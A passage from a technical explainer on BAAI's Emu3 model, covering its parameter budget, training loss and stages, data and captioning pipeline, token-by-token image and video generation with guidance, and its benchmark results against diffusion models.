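| Attention, one layer | 2 × 4,096² + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 41.9 million |
| Per-position network, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million |
| All 32 layers | 32 × 218.1 million | 6.98 billion |
| Input table | 184,622 × 4,096 | 0.76 billion |
| Output table | 184,622 × 4,096 | 0.76 billion |
| **Total** | | **8.49 billion** |

The seven weight files in BAAI's *Emu3-Chat* repository total 33.97 GB. At four bytes per parameter, that is 8.49 billion parameters, which confirms the estimate.

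Only 268 million of these parameters, about 3%, belong to the vision tokens, and the separate tokenizer has somewhat over 270 million. Adding images and video to the language model therefore requires few extra parameters, and the main burden is the length of the sequences.

### The loss and its balance between text and images

Since everything is a token, BAAI can train on all of it with the usual next-token penalty, known as cross-entropy. The only change is a smaller weight for vision tokens:

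$$L=-\sum_t w_t\,\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is a vision token}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A single cross-entropy loss is simpler than Transfusion's recipe, which has to balance one loss for words against another for noise, but it has a drawback for images. If the correct token stands for a patch of blue sky and the model predicts a token for an almost identical patch, squared error would be small. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct token, so favouring the near-identical patch is penalised as much as favouring a patch of brick wall. The model can still learn that several tokens are plausible in the same place, because different training images will have different ones there, but it needs many examples.

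*Emu3* explains the weight of 0.5 as a way to stop vision tokens from dominating training. Within a captioned image, it barely does that. With a 100-token caption and 4,096 vision tokens, and leaving out the markers, the image's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{0.5\times4{,}096}{0.5\times4{,}096+100}=\frac{2{,}048}{2{,}148}\approx95\%$$

Without the reduction, the vision tokens would have 98% of the weight. A weight of about 0.024 per vision token would give the caption and the image equal influence. In a five-second video with the same caption, the vision tokens have 99.8% of the weight even at 0.5. Their share of the actual penalty is probably higher still, because a vision token is usually harder to predict than a word. Only a few continuations are likely after "She filled the kettle and put it on the", but hundreds of slightly different tokens might fit the next patch of a gravel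 path.

The weight matters more across the whole training set, which also contains plain text. Emu3.5 uses the same 0.5, and Cui and colleagues report that plain text makes up 20% of the data in its first training stage. If that percentage counts tokens, and all the rest are vision tokens, halving their weight raises plain text's share of the total weight from 20% to 33%. So Emu3's language ability is preserved mostly by the plain text itself, with some help from the weight. The preprint doesn't compare 0.5 with other values, so it may well not be the best choice.

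### Two stages of pre-training

BAAI trained the transformer in two stages. The first started from random parameters and used only text and images, in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens. The second added video and raised the limit to 131,072 tokens. In both stages, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, started at $5\times10^{-5}$ and fell to zero along a cosine curve.

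Leaving video for later saves a great deal of computation. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the arithmetic it needs per token grows with the length of the sequence, while the rest of the arithmetic per token stays the same. With the dimensions above, attention accounts for roughly 8% of the arithmetic in a 5,120-token sequence and 69% in one of 131,072 tokens. Training on a token in a full-length video therefore takes about three times as much computation as training on a token in a short sequence. The model can learn what words mean and what objects look like from short sequences first, then use the long ones mainly to learn about motion.

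A sequence of 131,072 tokens takes a lot of memory, so BAAI split training across chips in three ways. Tensor parallelism divides the large matrices of each layer, context parallelism divides one long sequence, and data parallelism gives different sequences to different copies of the model.

Captioned images are much shorter than the second stage's limit, and padding them to full length would waste most of the computation, so BAAI packed several examples into one sequence without cutting any image in two. Based on the token counts in the table above, 30 captioned images fit into a sequence in the second stage, while only one fits in the first, with 849 tokens left over.

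The preprint doesn't state how many tokens Emu3 trained on, how BAAI divided them among text, images and video, or how much computing power it used. Without these figures, nobody outside BAAI can tell how much of Emu3's benchmark lead over an older system comes from next-token prediction and how much from more or better data.

### Choosing the text, images and videos

For text, BAAI reused the Chinese and English collection it had built for its Aquila2 language models. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists web pages, encyclopedias, scientific papers, books, program code and question-and-answer forums among the collection's contents. BAAI trained Aquila2 in phases, gradually reducing the share of web pages and adding textbooks, academic datasets and collections of instructions with answers. The 34-billion-parameter Aquila2 model trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens,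 which gives an idea of how much text was available for Emu3.

The training images came from the open web, BAAI's private collections and other AI systems. The preprint doesn't name those systems, but in 2024 most AI-generated pictures came from diffusion models. In *Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners*, Sun, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe how BAAI fine-tuned Emu2, Emu3's predecessor, partly on pictures from Midjourney and DALL-E 3. Although Emu3 has no diffusion component, it was very probably trained on images from diffusion models.

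BAAI first removed every image smaller than 512 × 512 pixels. It then scored the rest with an aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, and kept those with a score of at least 5.5. A lower-scoring image could still qualify if it had little text and wasn't all one colour. Without this exception, the dataset would have lost many ordinary, unattractive pictures that show what the world looks like.

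These rules tend to exclude pictures of documents, which are often plain and full of text. BAAI therefore added a separate set of several million images with material to read, including charts, tables and pages of text. It selected them with the method used for an earlier dataset, DenseFusion.

Videos went through four steps, modelled on the pipeline for Stable Video Diffusion:

- **Cutting.** Software split each video into scenes wherever the content changed abruptly or the picture faded in or out.
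- **Text.** BAAI removed clips with too much writing on the screen.
- **Motion.** An optical-flow network estimated how far each pixel moves between frames. BAAI divided the average movement by the length of the frame's shorter side and dropped clips with very little or very much motion.
- **Appearance.** The aesthetic predictor scored three frames from each clip, and BAAI discarded the clip if the lowest score was below 5.

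The motion filter matters especially for next-token prediction because a model can predict most tokens in a nearly still clip by copying them from the previous grid. It would then get a low penalty without learning how things move.

### Captions from a model with a CLIP encoder

Text that accompanies images on the web is often short or has little to do with what they show. If the kettle picture were captioned "Sunday morning", the model would learn almost nothing about kettles from it. BAAI therefore replaced such text with long, detailed descriptions written by AI.

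BAAI first had GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, describe about a million images. It used these descriptions to fine-tune a 17-billion-parameter version of Emu2, which then captioned the full dataset. For video, GPT-4V described the content and motion in eight frames from each clip, and people corrected some of the results. BAAI then fine-tuned its image captioner on these descriptions to caption video. The video captioner used 12 frames from each clip under 20 seconds, and BAAI cut longer clips into pieces of 10 to 20 seconds. In a clip of almost 20 seconds, the frames are about 1.6 seconds apart, so the captioner could miss a short event, such as a glass falling off a table and breaking.

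Sun and colleagues built the 37-billion-parameter Emu2 from three pretrained parts: the CLIP-type vision encoder EVA-02-CLIP-E-plus, the language model LLaMA-33B and, for producing images, the diffusion model SDXL. Their paper doesn't describe the 17-billion-parameter version, but its size suggests the same design with a smaller language model. Subtracting LLaMA's 33 billion parameters from 37 billion leaves about 4 billion for the encoder, and subtracting those from 17 billion leaves about 13 billion, the size of the next smaller LLaMA.

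BAAI's claim that it trained Emu3 from scratch is true of the parameters, which started out random. The finished model contains no part of CLIP or of a pretrained language model. The code repository for *Emu3* goes further, describing the ability to understand images as "achieved without depending on a CLIP and a pretrained LLM". Emu3 runs without either, but BAAI relied on both to make it. Most of what Emu3 learned about connecting words with pictures came from captions written by a model that contained both, and that model had learned from GPT-4V what a good caption looks like. BAAI also relied on CLIP when choosing the images, because it used LAION's aesthetic predictor, which works on CLIP's vectors.

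This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, including its mistakes. If the captioner often mentions a spoon beside the cup when there isn't one, Emu3 learns to make the same mistake when it describes images, and to treat the word "spoon" as only a weak hint that a spoon should appear when it generates them.

The captions don't make Emu3's comparison with its rivals unfair, because those models were built with similar help. LLaVA, for example, was trained on GPT-4-written conversations about images, and it also used CLIP's encoder and a pretrained language model. Emu3 is evidence that a finished model can do without a vision encoder, but because of the captions, it doesn't show whether anyone could have built it if CLIP had never existed.

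### What BAAI changed for Emu3.5

For the successor, BAAI kept the template, the special tokens and the weight of 0.5, and changed nearly everything else about pre-training.

| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.5 billion | 34.1 billion |
| Starting point | Random parameters | Qwen3 |
| Training tokens | Not stated | 10.3 trillion, then 3.5 trillion |
| Maximum sequence length | 5,120, then 131,072 | 32,768 |
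| Main visual data | Captioned images and clips | Video frames interleaved with speech |
| Starting or peak learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$ in both stages | $5\times10^{-4}$, then $1\times10^{-5}$ |

Cui and colleagues put the total at about 13 trillion tokens, although the figures for the two stages add up to 13.8 trillion. In both stages, 55% of the data was interleaved video. BAAI made this data from about 63 million internet videos, averaging 6.5 minutes each. It took still frames from each scene, transcribed the speech, and arranged the frames and words in the order they occurred. In a cooking video, the sequence might contain a frame of chopped onions, the words "now fry them until they're golden", and a frame of the onions in the pan. The model has to predict the words from the first picture and the next picture from the words, so the same sequence trains it both to interpret images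 and to generate them.

The videos yielded 0.27 frames per second on average, or about one every four seconds. At 1,024 tokens per frame, a sequence of 32,768 tokens holds around 30 frames and some speech, which covers nearly two minutes. Emu3 needed a sequence four times as long to cover five seconds. Emu3.5's transformer no longer learns how things move between frames a twenty-fourth of a second apart, but it can learn how one step leads to the next in a recipe or a repair. Cui and colleagues describe the earlier Emu models as focused mainly on short or small-scale data, which they see as a weakness.

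Interleaved video also made BAAI less dependent on AI captions. In the first stage, these videos came only with transcripts from a speech-recognition model. BAAI added summaries and captions in the second stage, and it used Qwen2.5-VL, a compositional system from Alibaba, to write new captions for the ordinary image-text and video-text pairs. Most of the images and clips in these roughly 500 million image pairs and 30 million video pairs came from Emu3's training data, so Emu3's image collection was probably in the hundreds of millions.

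In another respect, Emu3.5 relies more on earlier models than Emu3 did, because BAAI initialized it from Alibaba's pretrained language model Qwen3. Its 64 layers have the same dimensions as those of Qwen3-32B and hold 31.2 billion of its 34.1 billion parameters. The parameters for vision tokens couldn't come from Qwen3, but they are a small part of the total. Starting from Qwen3 was a sensible way to save computation, but it gave up one of the things that had set Emu3 apart from LLaVA and Show-o, which both start from pretrained language models.

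It is hard to judge how much of Qwen3 survived. The learning rate in the first stage was ten times that of Emu3 and more than three times the peak that Zhang and colleagues used to train their 34-billion-parameter Aquila2 from scratch. Large adjustments over 10 trillion tokens may have overwritten much of what Qwen3 had learned. But a fifth of those tokens were plain text, which would have helped preserve or rebuild its language ability. Cui and colleagues report no comparison run from random parameters in their account of pre-training, so Emu3 remains the better test of whether next-token prediction can teach one network language and vision together from the start.

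## Generating an image or video by sampling tokens

After pre-training, Emu3's transformer can already produce pictures by continuing a caption with vision tokens. But next-token prediction trains a model to imitate its whole training set, including dull pictures. BAAI therefore trained the model further to produce better pictures and released the result as Emu3-Gen.

### Fine-tuning on better pictures

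The first step, which the preprint of *Emu3* calls quality fine-tuning, keeps next-token prediction but counts only the penalties for vision tokens:

$$L_{\text{QFT}}=-\sum_{t\in V}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $V$ is the set of positions that hold vision tokens. The caption is still in the context, so the model keeps learning how "red" and "kettle" should affect the picture. It no longer gets a penalty for predicting the caption's own words badly. That suits a model that will only draw, but nothing in this step maintains its ability to write. The Transformers documentation for *Emu3* accordingly tells users to load one set of parameters for generating images and a different set for generating text.

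BAAI chose the images by averaging three scores that predict how much people will like a picture: HPSv2.1, MPS and the LAION aesthetic score. The networks that produce these scores all build on CLIP, so CLIP influenced this stage of Emu3's training too. For video, BAAI used high-quality sources and filtered strictly for resolution and motion.

This step also raised the resolution from 512 to 720 pixels. A square image now takes a 90 × 90 grid, or 8,100 vision tokens, nearly twice as many as before.

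### Learning from people's choices

Fine-tuning on good pictures doesn't teach the model which of its own pictures are bad, so BAAI also trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2023.

BAAI collected prompts from users and had the fine-tuned model generate 8 to 10 images for each. Three people then judged every image on its visual appeal and how well it matched the prompt. For each prompt, BAAI kept only the highest-scoring image, $x^+$, and the lowest-scoring one, $x^-$.

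DPO trains the model to make the better image more probable and the worse one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this step. In its standard form, the loss for a prompt $c$ is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first fraction measures how much more probable the better image has become since DPO began, and the second does the same for the worse image. The constant $\beta$ sets how large the gap between the two fractions must be for the loss to be small.

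At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the better image by 5 and lowers that of the worse one by 5. With $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, the loss falls to −ln σ(1), or about 0.31. The better image is then about 148 times as probable as before. Because the probability of an image is a product over 8,100 tokens, this requires an average increase of only 0.06% in each token's probability.

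The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two images, so training can reduce the loss by making both less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. A model that went far in this direction would start to produce images unlike either. BAAI combined DPO with the ordinary next-token loss, which counteracts this.

For DPO, BAAI stored the tokens that the model had sampled, because converting the finished images back into tokens would have given different ones. The decoder changes details when it turns tokens into pixels, so the encoder may match parts of the image to different codebook entries. With re-encoded tokens, people's judgments of the images would have been attached to sequences that the model never generated and that decode to slightly different images.

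According to the preprint, people preferred the images generated after DPO on both criteria, although most automated scores fell slightly. Nobody outside BAAI can repeat the DPO step with BAAI's own code. Ecosyste.ms' *Next-Token Prediction is All You Need*, a 2025 copy of the project's front page, still lists the DPO training scripts as unfinished. It also describes Emu3-Gen only as the post-trained model for generating images and video, so it isn't clear whether the public version includes DPO.

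### From a prompt to 8,100 tokens

Suppose a user asks for "a red kettle on a gas stove." The example script in the code repository for *Emu3* first adds the words "masterpiece, film grained, best quality." BAAI's processing code then works out the grid from the requested shape and an area of 518,400 pixels, which is 720 × 720. A square picture gets the size text "90\*90", and a 16:9 picture gets "68\*120". The transformer therefore starts from this sequence:

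```
[BOS] a red kettle on a gas stove. masterpiece, film grained,
best quality. [SOV] 90*90 [SOT]
```

The code then repeats the following steps for every token:

1. The transformer computes a score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary.
2. Guidance adjusts the logits to strengthen the influence of the prompt.
3. A constraint removes every token that would break the grid.
4. The code keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest remaining logits and discards the others.
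5. It converts the logits of those tokens into probabilities, draws one token at random, and adds it to the sequence.

Step 4 is called top-k sampling, which Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the manual for the software library that runs the model, defines as keeping the $k$ most probable tokens. Keeping the top 2,048 of the codebook's 32,768 entries excludes the other 30,720. Without this cutoff, even if those had a combined probability of only 1% at each step, a picture would contain about 81 of them, and some would be visibly wrong patches. For its benchmark tests, BAAI kept 16,384 tokens, half of the codebook, but it also used stronger guidance, which makes unlikely tokens even less likely.

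The constraint in step 3 comes from code that BAAI (2024) published with the model. The code counts the tokens since [SOT] and forces [EOL] after every 90 vision tokens. After the ninetieth row, it forces [EOF], [EOV] and [EOS] in that order. At all other positions, it allows only vision tokens. A square picture therefore takes 8,193 tokens, made up of 8,100 sampled vision tokens and 93 forced tokens.

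Without the constraint, the model could end a row after 89 vision tokens or put a word in the middle of one. To decode the image, BAAI's processing code splits the sequence at each [EOL], picks out the vision tokens in each piece, and stacks the pieces into a rectangle. The code ignores a stray word, which leaves that row one token short. The rows must be the same length to form a rectangle, so a single short row would stop the program with an error and the user would get no image.

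Once the grid is complete, the vision tokenizer's decoder turns it into pixels.

### Guidance on logits

An image model can often predict the next patch fairly well without using the prompt. If the last few patches show a white wall, the next one probably does too, whatever the user asked for. Classifier-free guidance corrects for this by comparing predictions made with and without the prompt. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans developed it for diffusion models, and BAAI applies it to tokens.

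At each step, the transformer runs twice on the same vision tokens, once after the user's prompt and once after a fallback prompt. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, write the combination of the two sets of logits as

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{prompt}}+\lambda\,(\ell_{\text{prompt}}-\ell_{\text{fallback}})$$

The guidance value in Emu3's code equals $\lambda+1$, so its setting of 3.0 means $\lambda=2$:

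$$\ell=3\,\ell_{\text{prompt}}-2\,\ell_{\text{fallback}}$$

Suppose Emu3 has generated the image up to the point where the kettle could begin, and only three tokens are plausible next. The logits in this table are the natural logarithms of the probabilities.

| Next patch | Probability with prompt | Probability with fallback | Guided logit | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wall | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3(−0.69) − 2(−0.51) = −1.06 | 0.11 |
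| Red enamel | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3(−1.20) − 2(−2.30) = 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Grey steel | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3(−1.61) − 2(−1.20) = −2.42 | 0.03 |

Before guidance, the wall was the most likely patch even with the prompt. Guidance puts red enamel first because the prompt tripled its probability and made the other two patches less likely. In the benchmark tests, BAAI used a guidance value of 5.0 or 5.5. At 5.0, red enamel would get 99%, so samples would follow the prompt more reliably but vary little.

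Emu3's script uses a negative prompt as the fallback, although an empty prompt can also be used. The negative prompt lists things the user doesn't want, including "lowres", "bad hands", "missing fingers", "jpeg artifacts" and "watermark". Guidance then pushes the picture away from these and toward the request. The list also includes "text", so the default settings probably make it harder to generate a shop sign or a book cover with a title.

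Zhou and colleagues tested how much guidance contributes in Emu3 and two other autoregressive image models. They removed the randomness by always taking the token with the highest logit. When they used only the prompt's logits, the pictures were nearly one plain colour. When they used only the difference between the two sets of logits, the pictures had too much texture, with cluttered objects and backgrounds. Ordinary guidance gave recognisable pictures. Measurements of texture on 500 images per setting showed largely the same pattern.

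Their explanation is that the model's strongest tendency, with or without the prompt, is to repeat earlier tokens. Subtracting the logits computed without the prompt from those computed with it cancels most of this tendency and leaves what the prompt contributes. They also proved, for a simplified transformer with a single attention layer, that a well-trained model can develop this tendency simply because real images contain large areas of nearly uniform colour.

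This test is more extreme than Emu3's actual settings, which use random sampling and so would sometimes pick something other than a repetition even without guidance. Still, the result suggests that Emu3 depends heavily on guidance, which language models don't normally use. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because the transformer has to run twice for each token.

### Mistakes that the model can't take back

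The constraint ensures that the grid has the right shape, but not that its tokens make a good picture. Emu3 fills the grid row by row from the top and never changes a token after sampling it. If an unlucky draw starts a second spout on the kettle, all later tokens are conditioned on both spouts, and the most probable continuation is a kettle with two spouts.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens of a real image, but during generation it has to rely on tokens it has sampled itself, which training doesn't prepare it for well. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *RAE-AR* (2026), which studies autoregressive models that predict continuous vectors, describes how even a slight deviation in one token spreads to later ones and grows.

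*REAR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on models trained on ImageNet by letting them replace some of a real image's tokens in one of two ways. In the first, the model received the opening part of the sequence intact and generated the rest. In the second, the true tokens were scattered at random over the image, so the model's own tokens entered the context early. At a similar share of correct tokens, the images with scattered true tokens looked less like the original, as measured by LPIPS. In one example, a dog kept its position when the opening part was intact but not when the true tokens were scattered.

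The result is more striking because the scattered tokens give hints about every part of the picture, so one would expect them to help. But it may overstate the harm from early mistakes, because true tokens forced into a picture that has already developed differently clash with their surroundings, which doesn't happen in normal generation. The models were also much simpler than Emu3, and nobody has published the same test on Emu3.

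He and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for images than for text. A reader can still make sense of an unusual sequence of words, but vision tokens have to pass through a decoder trained only on tokens from real images, so a few odd combinations can distort the area around them.

A second test replaced wrong tokens with other wrong tokens whose codebook vectors were closer to those of the right tokens. The images became clearly more faithful, although the number of wrong tokens stayed the same. Emu3's cross-entropy loss does not account for this closeness either.

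To fix this, they replace random tokens in the context during training, so the model learns to continue from a flawed beginning, and also teach it the tokenizer's codebook vectors. These changes reduced FID, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, from 3.02 to 1.86. The *Emu3* preprint doesn't describe any such training. DPO may have helped somewhat, because its examples are sequences that the model sampled itself, including any mistakes.

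### Making a video and continuing it

To generate a video, Emu3 starts from a caption and text giving the size, then produces the grids in order. Because the model can attend to all earlier grids, it can keep the kettle the same red from the first second to the last. According to the preprint, the standard output is five seconds at 24 frames per second. The repository's example scripts show how to generate images and encode videos, but not how to generate videos.

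The same model can continue an existing clip. BAAI converted two seconds of video into tokens, and Emu3 predicted the tokens for the next two seconds. This needed no special training, because the model had already learned from its training videos to predict later grids from earlier ones. The preprint shows continuations of people and animals moving, objects interacting, and 3D animations.

Repeating the procedure with the newest footage as context makes the video longer. BAAI reports successfully predicting eight more seconds from a two-second clip. The preprint doesn't give a success rate or measure how the quality changes over those eight seconds, so the result shows that extending a video is possible but not how reliably it works. The preprint also describes the method as able to extend videos infinitely. The procedure can in principle continue forever, but that doesn't show how long the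 video quality would last.

One reason to expect trouble in long videos is Emu3's limited context. At 512 × 512, two seconds of video take up 49,932 tokens, including the row and frame markers. The context of 131,072 tokens can hold four seconds but not six, so if the model extends a two-second clip by two seconds at a time, it has to start dropping the original clip before it finishes the second extension. If a person walks behind a wall and comes out several seconds later, the tokens that encoded their face may be gone.

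The other reason is that mistakes accumulate. After the first continuation, the model increasingly predicts from footage it generated itself. A kettle might slowly change shape, or the colours might fade, without an obvious error in any single frame. *VideoMAR* (2025) found that its own autoregressive video model accumulated more error in later frames than in early ones.

*VideoMAR* reduced the drift by lowering the temperature for later frames, which makes the model pick the most probable options more often. It kept a higher temperature for the early frames, which determine how much movement the video has. That model predicts continuous vectors and generates many parts of a frame in parallel, so the same fix might not work for Emu3. Emu3's most probable tokens tend to be repetitions, so a low temperature could freeze the scene.

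BAAI also processed the generated videos with two networks that don't predict tokens. The first is a stabiliser, based on the part of Stable Video Diffusion that converts between frames and compressed grids. BAAI trained it on pairs of original clips and versions rebuilt by Emu3's tokenizer, so it learned to repair the damage done by the tokenizer. The second network enlarges the frames by a factor of four. BAAI's video benchmark scores are for the processed videos, so they measure Emu3 together with these two networks.

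### What replaces each part of a diffusion generator

| Task | Stable Diffusion | Emu3-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the prompt | Pretrained text encoder | The transformer |
| Creating the image | Denoising network | The same transformer |
| Source of variety | Random noise at the start | A random draw for each token |
| Following the prompt closely | Guidance on noise estimates | Guidance on logits |
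| Producing pixels | Learned image decoder | Learned decoder of the vision tokenizer |

Emu3 has no separate text encoder, since the prompt's tokens pass through the same 32 layers as the vision tokens. The transformer also replaces the denoising network. A diffusion model needs a few dozen steps to generate an image, but Emu3 has to sample 8,100 tokens one after another for a 720 × 720 picture. The time this takes is one of the main drawbacks of the design.

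Emu3 uses the same guidance formula as a diffusion model, but combines two sets of logits instead of two estimates of the noise. Negative prompts and phrases like "masterpiece, best quality" were also common among Stable Diffusion users well before Emu3.

Emu3's decoder differs less from Stable Diffusion 1.5's than its other parts do. For a 512 × 512 image, each model's learned decoder receives a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position and turns it into pixels. Stable Diffusion's numbers can take any value, but the four numbers at each position in Emu3's grid must match one of the 32,768 entries in its codebook.

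## How its images and videos compared with diffusion models

BAAI compared Emu3's images mainly with those from diffusion models released from 2022 to 2024. Its headline claim is about SDXL, which was 14 months old when the preprint came out. The preprint's tables don't include FLUX.1, a stronger diffusion model released the month before the preprint. BAAI ran its own tests of Emu3 but took most of the other models' scores from other papers. The main results in *Emu3* are below, with a dash where the preprint gives no score.

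| Model | Year | GenEval | T2I-CompBench, colour | DPG-Bench | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 63.18 | 9.93 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 74.65 | – |
| PixArt-alpha | 2023 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 71.11 | 7.32 |
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | 0.67 (rewritten prompts) | 0.81 | 83.50 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 0.74 | – | 84.08 (Medium version) | – |
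| Emu3 | 2024 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 80.60 | 12.8 |
| Emu3, rewritten prompts | 2024 | 0.66 | 0.79 | – | – |

### GenEval and the rewritten prompts

GenEval consists of 553 short prompts in six categories, and software scores the generated images. According to *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an object detector looks for the requested objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and the software compares the boxes around the objects to determine which one is above or to the left of the other. The overall score is the average of the six category scores.

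Emu3 scored 0.54 on the original prompts, slightly below SDXL's 0.55, according to the preprint's appendix. Its higher score of 0.66, close to DALL-E 3's 0.67, came after BAAI had GPT-4V expand the prompts. For example, "a red kettle left of a blue cup" might become a short paragraph that puts a shiny red kettle on the left side of a wooden table and then describes a blue cup on the right.

| GenEval category | SDXL | Emu3 | Emu3, rewritten | DALL-E 3, rewritten | Stable Diffusion 3 |
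|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Colour of each of two objects | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

About three quarters of the improvement comes from position and from giving two objects their own colours. These are the categories in which a longer description can spell out what the short prompt states only briefly.

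BAAI defends rewriting the prompts by saying that Emu3 learned from long synthetic captions, so very short prompts don't reflect what it can do. This is reasonable up to a point, because GPT-4V only rewrites the text and Emu3 still has to put the objects in the right places. A product could also include a rewriter, as DALL-E 3 does, so it is fair to compare Emu3's score of 0.66 on rewritten prompts with DALL-E 3's 0.67. SDXL's 0.55 isn't a fair comparison because SDXL was given the short prompts.

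Rewriting prompts helps diffusion models too. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, it raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 69.8% to 79.2%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's from 69.6% to 82.5%, and FLUX.1-dev's from 62.9% to 79.6%. Emu3's gain of 12 points is within that range, although its rewritten prompts were different. Emu3 was therefore far behind Stable Diffusion 3 both when the two models were given short prompts and when a language model expanded them. Kamath and colleagues tested SDXL only on the short prompts because its training hadn't used rewriting, so their study has no SDXL score for rewritten prompts to compare with Emu3's 0.66.

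Small differences in GenEval scores mean little. In the same study, people judged 56.6% of SDXL's images correct, while the software passed 53.5%. That 3-point difference is larger than the gap between Emu3 and SDXL on the original prompts.

### Tests with more detailed prompts

T2I-CompBench tests whether a model attaches the right property to the right object, as in a prompt for a round clock and a square picture frame. BAAI generated ten images per prompt, and an image-reading model called BLIP-VQA scored them. The results followed the same pattern as on GenEval. With the original prompts, Emu3 scored below SDXL on colour (0.61 against 0.64) and shape (0.47 against 0.54) but above it on texture (0.62 against 0.56). With rewritten prompts, it beat SDXL on all three but remained below DALL-E 3.

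DPG-Bench is better evidence for Emu3, because its prompts are already long and detailed. Another image-reading model, mPLUG-large, answers a set of questions about each picture, such as whether an object is the colour the prompt specified. Emu3 scored 80.60, about 6 points above SDXL and 3 below DALL-E 3. The version trained further with DPO, the preference method described earlier, scored 81.60 overall and 90.61 for relations between objects, where DALL-E 3 scored practically the same, at 90.58.

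These results suggest that Emu3's transformer does the job of a diffusion model's text encoder well. But part of its lead over SDXL may come from a limit on prompt length. SDXL uses CLIP's text encoder, which can take only 77 tokens, so it may never process the end of a long DPG-Bench prompt. PixArt-Sigma, a diffusion model that uses a large language model's encoder instead, scored 80.54, almost the same as Emu3.

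DPG-Bench also scores the content of some images wrongly. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a replacement, shows examples and criticises GenEval for depending on its object detector.

### Why FID got worse when people liked the pictures better

FID doesn't measure whether any particular picture matches its prompt. It compares a large set of generated images with a set of real photographs, using features that a pretrained recognition network computes for each image:

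$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary within each set. A model can therefore get a bad FID because its average features differ from those of real images or because its images vary too little.

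BAAI tested Emu3 on 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Emu3's FID was 12.8 (lower is better), less than half the 26.74 of Chameleon, the earlier attempt to make images by pure next-token prediction. Emu3 still scored worse than every diffusion model for which the preprint gives an FID, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022. Transfusion, the hybrid that kept diffusion for images, scored 6.78.

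A model with a worse FID can still make pictures that people prefer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a better FID than DALL-E 2 in the preprint's table, but it comes last of 165 entries on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by users' blind votes. DALL-E 2 is two places and 87 points higher.

DPO took Emu3's FID from 12.8 to 19.3, even though BAAI's voters preferred the pictures made after it. A simplified case with only one feature, say how vivid the colours are, shows how both can happen. With one feature, the formula reduces to

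$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose real photographs have an average vividness of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model's pictures start with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8. The distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Then people keep choosing the more vivid of two pictures, and training moves the average to 6.5 and narrows the standard deviation to 1.2. The distance is now 2.25 + 0.64 = 2.89, ten times as large, and it grew because the model learned what people like.

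MS-COCO has many photos of cluttered kitchens and badly lit scenes, which few people would pick as the best of eight. The preprint similarly attributes the slight declines in other automated scores to its preference data, which emphasised overall aesthetic quality. With the rewriter, for example, GenEval fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

DPO may not account for all of the rise in FID from 12.8 to 19.3, however. According to the preprint's appendix, BAAI tested Emu3 at 512 × 512 pixels and the DPO version at 720 × 720. Quality fine-tuning raised the resolution to 720, so the 512-pixel images may come from the model before that step. If they do, the change combines the effects of quality fine-tuning, DPO and resolution. Cui and colleagues, however, list Emu3's pre-DPO scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench as results at 720 × 720.

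### What BAAI's voters preferred

Because automated scores can differ from human preferences like this, BAAI also ran a human study. Three people rated the images for each of 100 prompts collected from users, judging visual quality and how well the images followed the prompt. The overall score was a weighted average of the two ratings. BAAI compared models on both English and Chinese prompts, and Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2.

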